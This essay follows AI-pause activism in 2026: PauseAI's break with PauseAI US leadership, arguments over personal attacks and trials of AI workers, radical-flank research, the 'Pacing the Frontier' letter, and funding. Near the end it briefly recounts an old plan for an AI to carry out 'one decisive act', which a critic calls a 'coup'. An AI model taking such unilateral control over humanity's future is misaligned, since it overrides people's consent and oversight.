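Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI emailed its supporters to say it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It endorsed criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also thought the AI safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause, and that shaming people would make it harder for them to do so. It said it looked forward to working with its American supporters.

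The stated dispute was about personal attacks, not technology. PauseAI didn't accuse Elmore of being a Luddite or of admitting the wrong allies, and both groups still wanted the same pause. Some readers suspected that money also mattered, since funders who disliked PauseAI US might avoid any group that shared its name.

The email was consistent with *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, in which PauseAI had asked its community to be "open, respectful and welcoming" after the attacks on Sam Altman and his home.

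Elmore did not back down. *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira's interview from that autumn, links to her essay on infighting. She took the essay's title from the rival Judean rebel groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, and rejected the idea that such groups should just get along. She had already defended her methods by arguing that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also believed that calling people out brought in donations and recruits.

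### Whether campaigners should judge people's character

Several people who disliked Elmore's posts still thought PauseAI had chosen a bad rule. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people have to judge character to decide whom to trust. A government considering a voluntary agreement with AI companies, for example, needs to know whether their leaders keep promises. Another compared unfair attacks to exaggerated claims about AI's dangers. Campaigners should correct the exaggerations, but nobody would suggest they stop discussing the dangers.

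A defender of the rule argued that an organisation should stick to facts that people can check, such as a company dropping a safety promise, and let individuals draw their own conclusions about the people responsible. The defender's reasons were that an organisation can't see into anyone's mind and that its supporters tend to repeat whatever it says. This approach would allow most of the criticism that matters without the movement taking official positions on who is evil. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut its ties, though he did not endorse every reason it had given. He said that in PauseAI's place he would probably change the organisation's name.

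Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers, was harder to settle. Oliver Habryka supported trials, arguing that societies use courts instead of violence and that some of these employees themselves put the chance of causing human extinction above 10 per cent. Others objected that the original trials punished people under laws written afterwards, though Habryka said he wanted prosecutors to use existing law. Another objection was that people who expect punishment have a reason to keep fighting.

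That last objection affects who will join a pause coalition. A safety researcher at an AI company could publish evidence that PauseAI can show to politicians, but she is less likely to help people who want to put her on trial. PauseAI's rule mainly protects technologists like her, since few illustrators or pastors have worked for an AI company. Elmore is willing to lose some of these technologists because she thinks their work is a large part of the problem.

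### What research on radical flanks supports

Some readers hoped the two organisations could help each other by playing good cop and bad cop. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and have tested whether it helps the moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more if they also read about a group that used tactics such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

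Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed the same Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because something else could have caused both changes.

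A radical group may lose support itself even when it helps the moderates. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protest actions, a category that included inflammatory rhetoric, made people less supportive of the movement that used them.

None of these studies tested personal criticism of AI researchers, and the moderates in them had a separate name. People can compare PauseAI favourably with PauseAI US only if they know the two are different organisations. Before the disendorsement, one British supporter hesitated to join PauseAI for fear that it approved of Elmore's approach. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes another person who went to a PauseAI event and found its strategy and message more reasonable than expected. If the effect from the experiments applies here at all, PauseAI would benefit more if it had a different name from PauseAI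 US than if PauseAI US became less outspoken.

The research also doesn't support letting anti-technology allies widen the campaign's aims. In the experiments, extreme tactics made the moderates look better, but an extreme agenda did not. A coalition partner who wants to ban all AI therefore wouldn't necessarily make a pause on frontier training look modest.

### Elmore's forecast of a split

Elmore's quarrel with technologists began well before the disendorsement. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, which she wrote while raising money for 2026, she told effective altruists that she no longer considered herself one of them. She predicted that their movement, if it survived, would split into a camp that supported the AI industry, justifying this with talk of abundance or the Singularity, and a camp that opposed it, mostly through advocacy like PauseAI's. She thought useful technical safety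 work would come only after a pause, when regulators outside the companies had real power.

She blamed effective altruists for assuming that AI safety means staying on good terms with the companies. PauseAI US was open to anyone who wanted a pause, and she was moving away from a group that largely shared her fear of extinction, towards people whose main common ground with her was that demand.

One reader thought the disagreement was less dramatic, and that reasonable people could differ about how well a protest movement would work, how much safety research was possible inside the companies, and how likely AI was to kill everyone. Elmore replied that this list took too many of the movement's assumptions for granted. Another reader pointed out that PauseAI US had done very well in a vote on where the forum should donate, and that many of Elmore's posts were popular there. She answered that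 younger and less involved members liked a pause, but the core community in the Bay Area was the problem.

Her forecast is hard to test because she gave no date and did not say what would count as a split. The campaign group Irreplaceable fits the second camp fairly well. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, the group launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate movement and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. It wants AI paused and put under public control. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, which effective altruists have funded. Protos, which is hostile to effective altruism, suggests that the campaign only pretends to be grassroots.

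The forecast fits the companies' own employees less well, because many of them had started to ask for a slowdown without leaving the industry.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", backing a slower approach to frontier AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on how fast to proceed, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

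Pacing is weaker than a pause. Evaluators inside a company might find a danger sooner, but they don't slow anything by themselves. The second and third steps could slow training a great deal, depending on what the companies and governments agreed to.

A slowdown designed by technologists would appeal to pro-technology people who fear that restrictions will be too broad. Technologists know the difference between a frontier training run and an image generator, and nobody can plausibly call them Luddites. Most of them presumably want to resume faster progress once it is safe. The biologists who paused work on splicing DNA in 1974 were in a similar position, and their moratorium soon ended. If a few companies and governments could agree on a slowdown, the campaign would not need to bargain over rules on copyright, chatbots or data centres to get one.

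Governments can also act without a mass movement. A reader of da Rui and Fournes's plan, who works at the French safety centre CeSIA, pointed out that no visible public campaign had requested the one-off American ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. Fournes conceded that politicians don't always need public pressure. But he argued that another president could undo such a decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international pause would need support that survives elections.

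Company leaders are not reliable substitutes for voters either. They can change their minds when a competitor gets ahead, and an employee who signed a letter can't stop a training run. The companies' support for regulation did not persuade the American government to regulate them. According to Formosa Deportiva, President Trump wanted AI companies to "self-police", although they were among those asking for federal and international rules. Republican voters and churches might have more influence over him than engineers who sign another letter.

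When technologists back a slowdown, campaigners therefore have less need of broader allies to design the policy or defend it against the charge of Luddism. They still need those allies almost as much when a government has to impose the policy on unwilling companies. Like a pause, a slowdown would also do nothing for allies whom existing AI has already harmed.

### How campaigners reacted

PauseAI used the new interest to ask for more. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Fournes wrote *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, which urged people in AI safety to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians. He still asked for a treaty, and suggested that Trump negotiate one with Xi Jinping and that Britain convene a summit.

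Fournes especially wanted his readers to contact conservatives, because "survival is a non-partisan issue". When someone pointed out that most Republican voters were "anti-AI", he thanked them and said he would add it. The exchange shows how hard it is to keep a distance from general anti-AI sentiment when that sentiment might help win a treaty.

Some technologists kept their distance from PauseAI too. The reader from CeSIA was puzzled that people who agreed with slowing AI down did not seem to want to be associated with the group. Fournes answered that PauseAI had far less money and reach than the Future of Life Institute, and that people like Yoshua Bengio stayed away from its advocacy to protect a position in the middle. An insiders' letter lets such people ask for restraint without joining a protest group, so it could bring in supporters whom PauseAI would never have reached.

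In her interview with Shapira, Elmore discussed a pause and "Pacing the Frontier" as alternatives. She also attacked Yudkowsky over who should decide humanity's future. In 2004 he had proposed that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Elmore objected that he had never asked for humanity's consent. He had also once planned for his institute to build an AI and use it for one decisive act, a plan she called a "coup". Shapira replied that the proposal already took consent into account, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer.

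AI ethics activists had made much the same complaint in 2023. It also applies to pacing, because an agreement among a few chief executives would leave most people with no say over when AI development speeds up again.

Broader alliances kept growing alongside the insiders' campaign. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped found, has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its organisers object to "a handful of corporations" deciding everyone's future, but they want to build AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", so members need not support a pause. PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by October. Formosa Deportiva reports that several campaigns against faster AI development get their money from people in the technology industry.

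PauseAI started the summer with enough money to last until October, and a donation then added about two months. On 25 November, Vael Gates, who had founded a grassroots AI safety group, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that such groups were still badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thought the chance to slow AI down would probably be short, and that more money would be useful within weeks rather than months.
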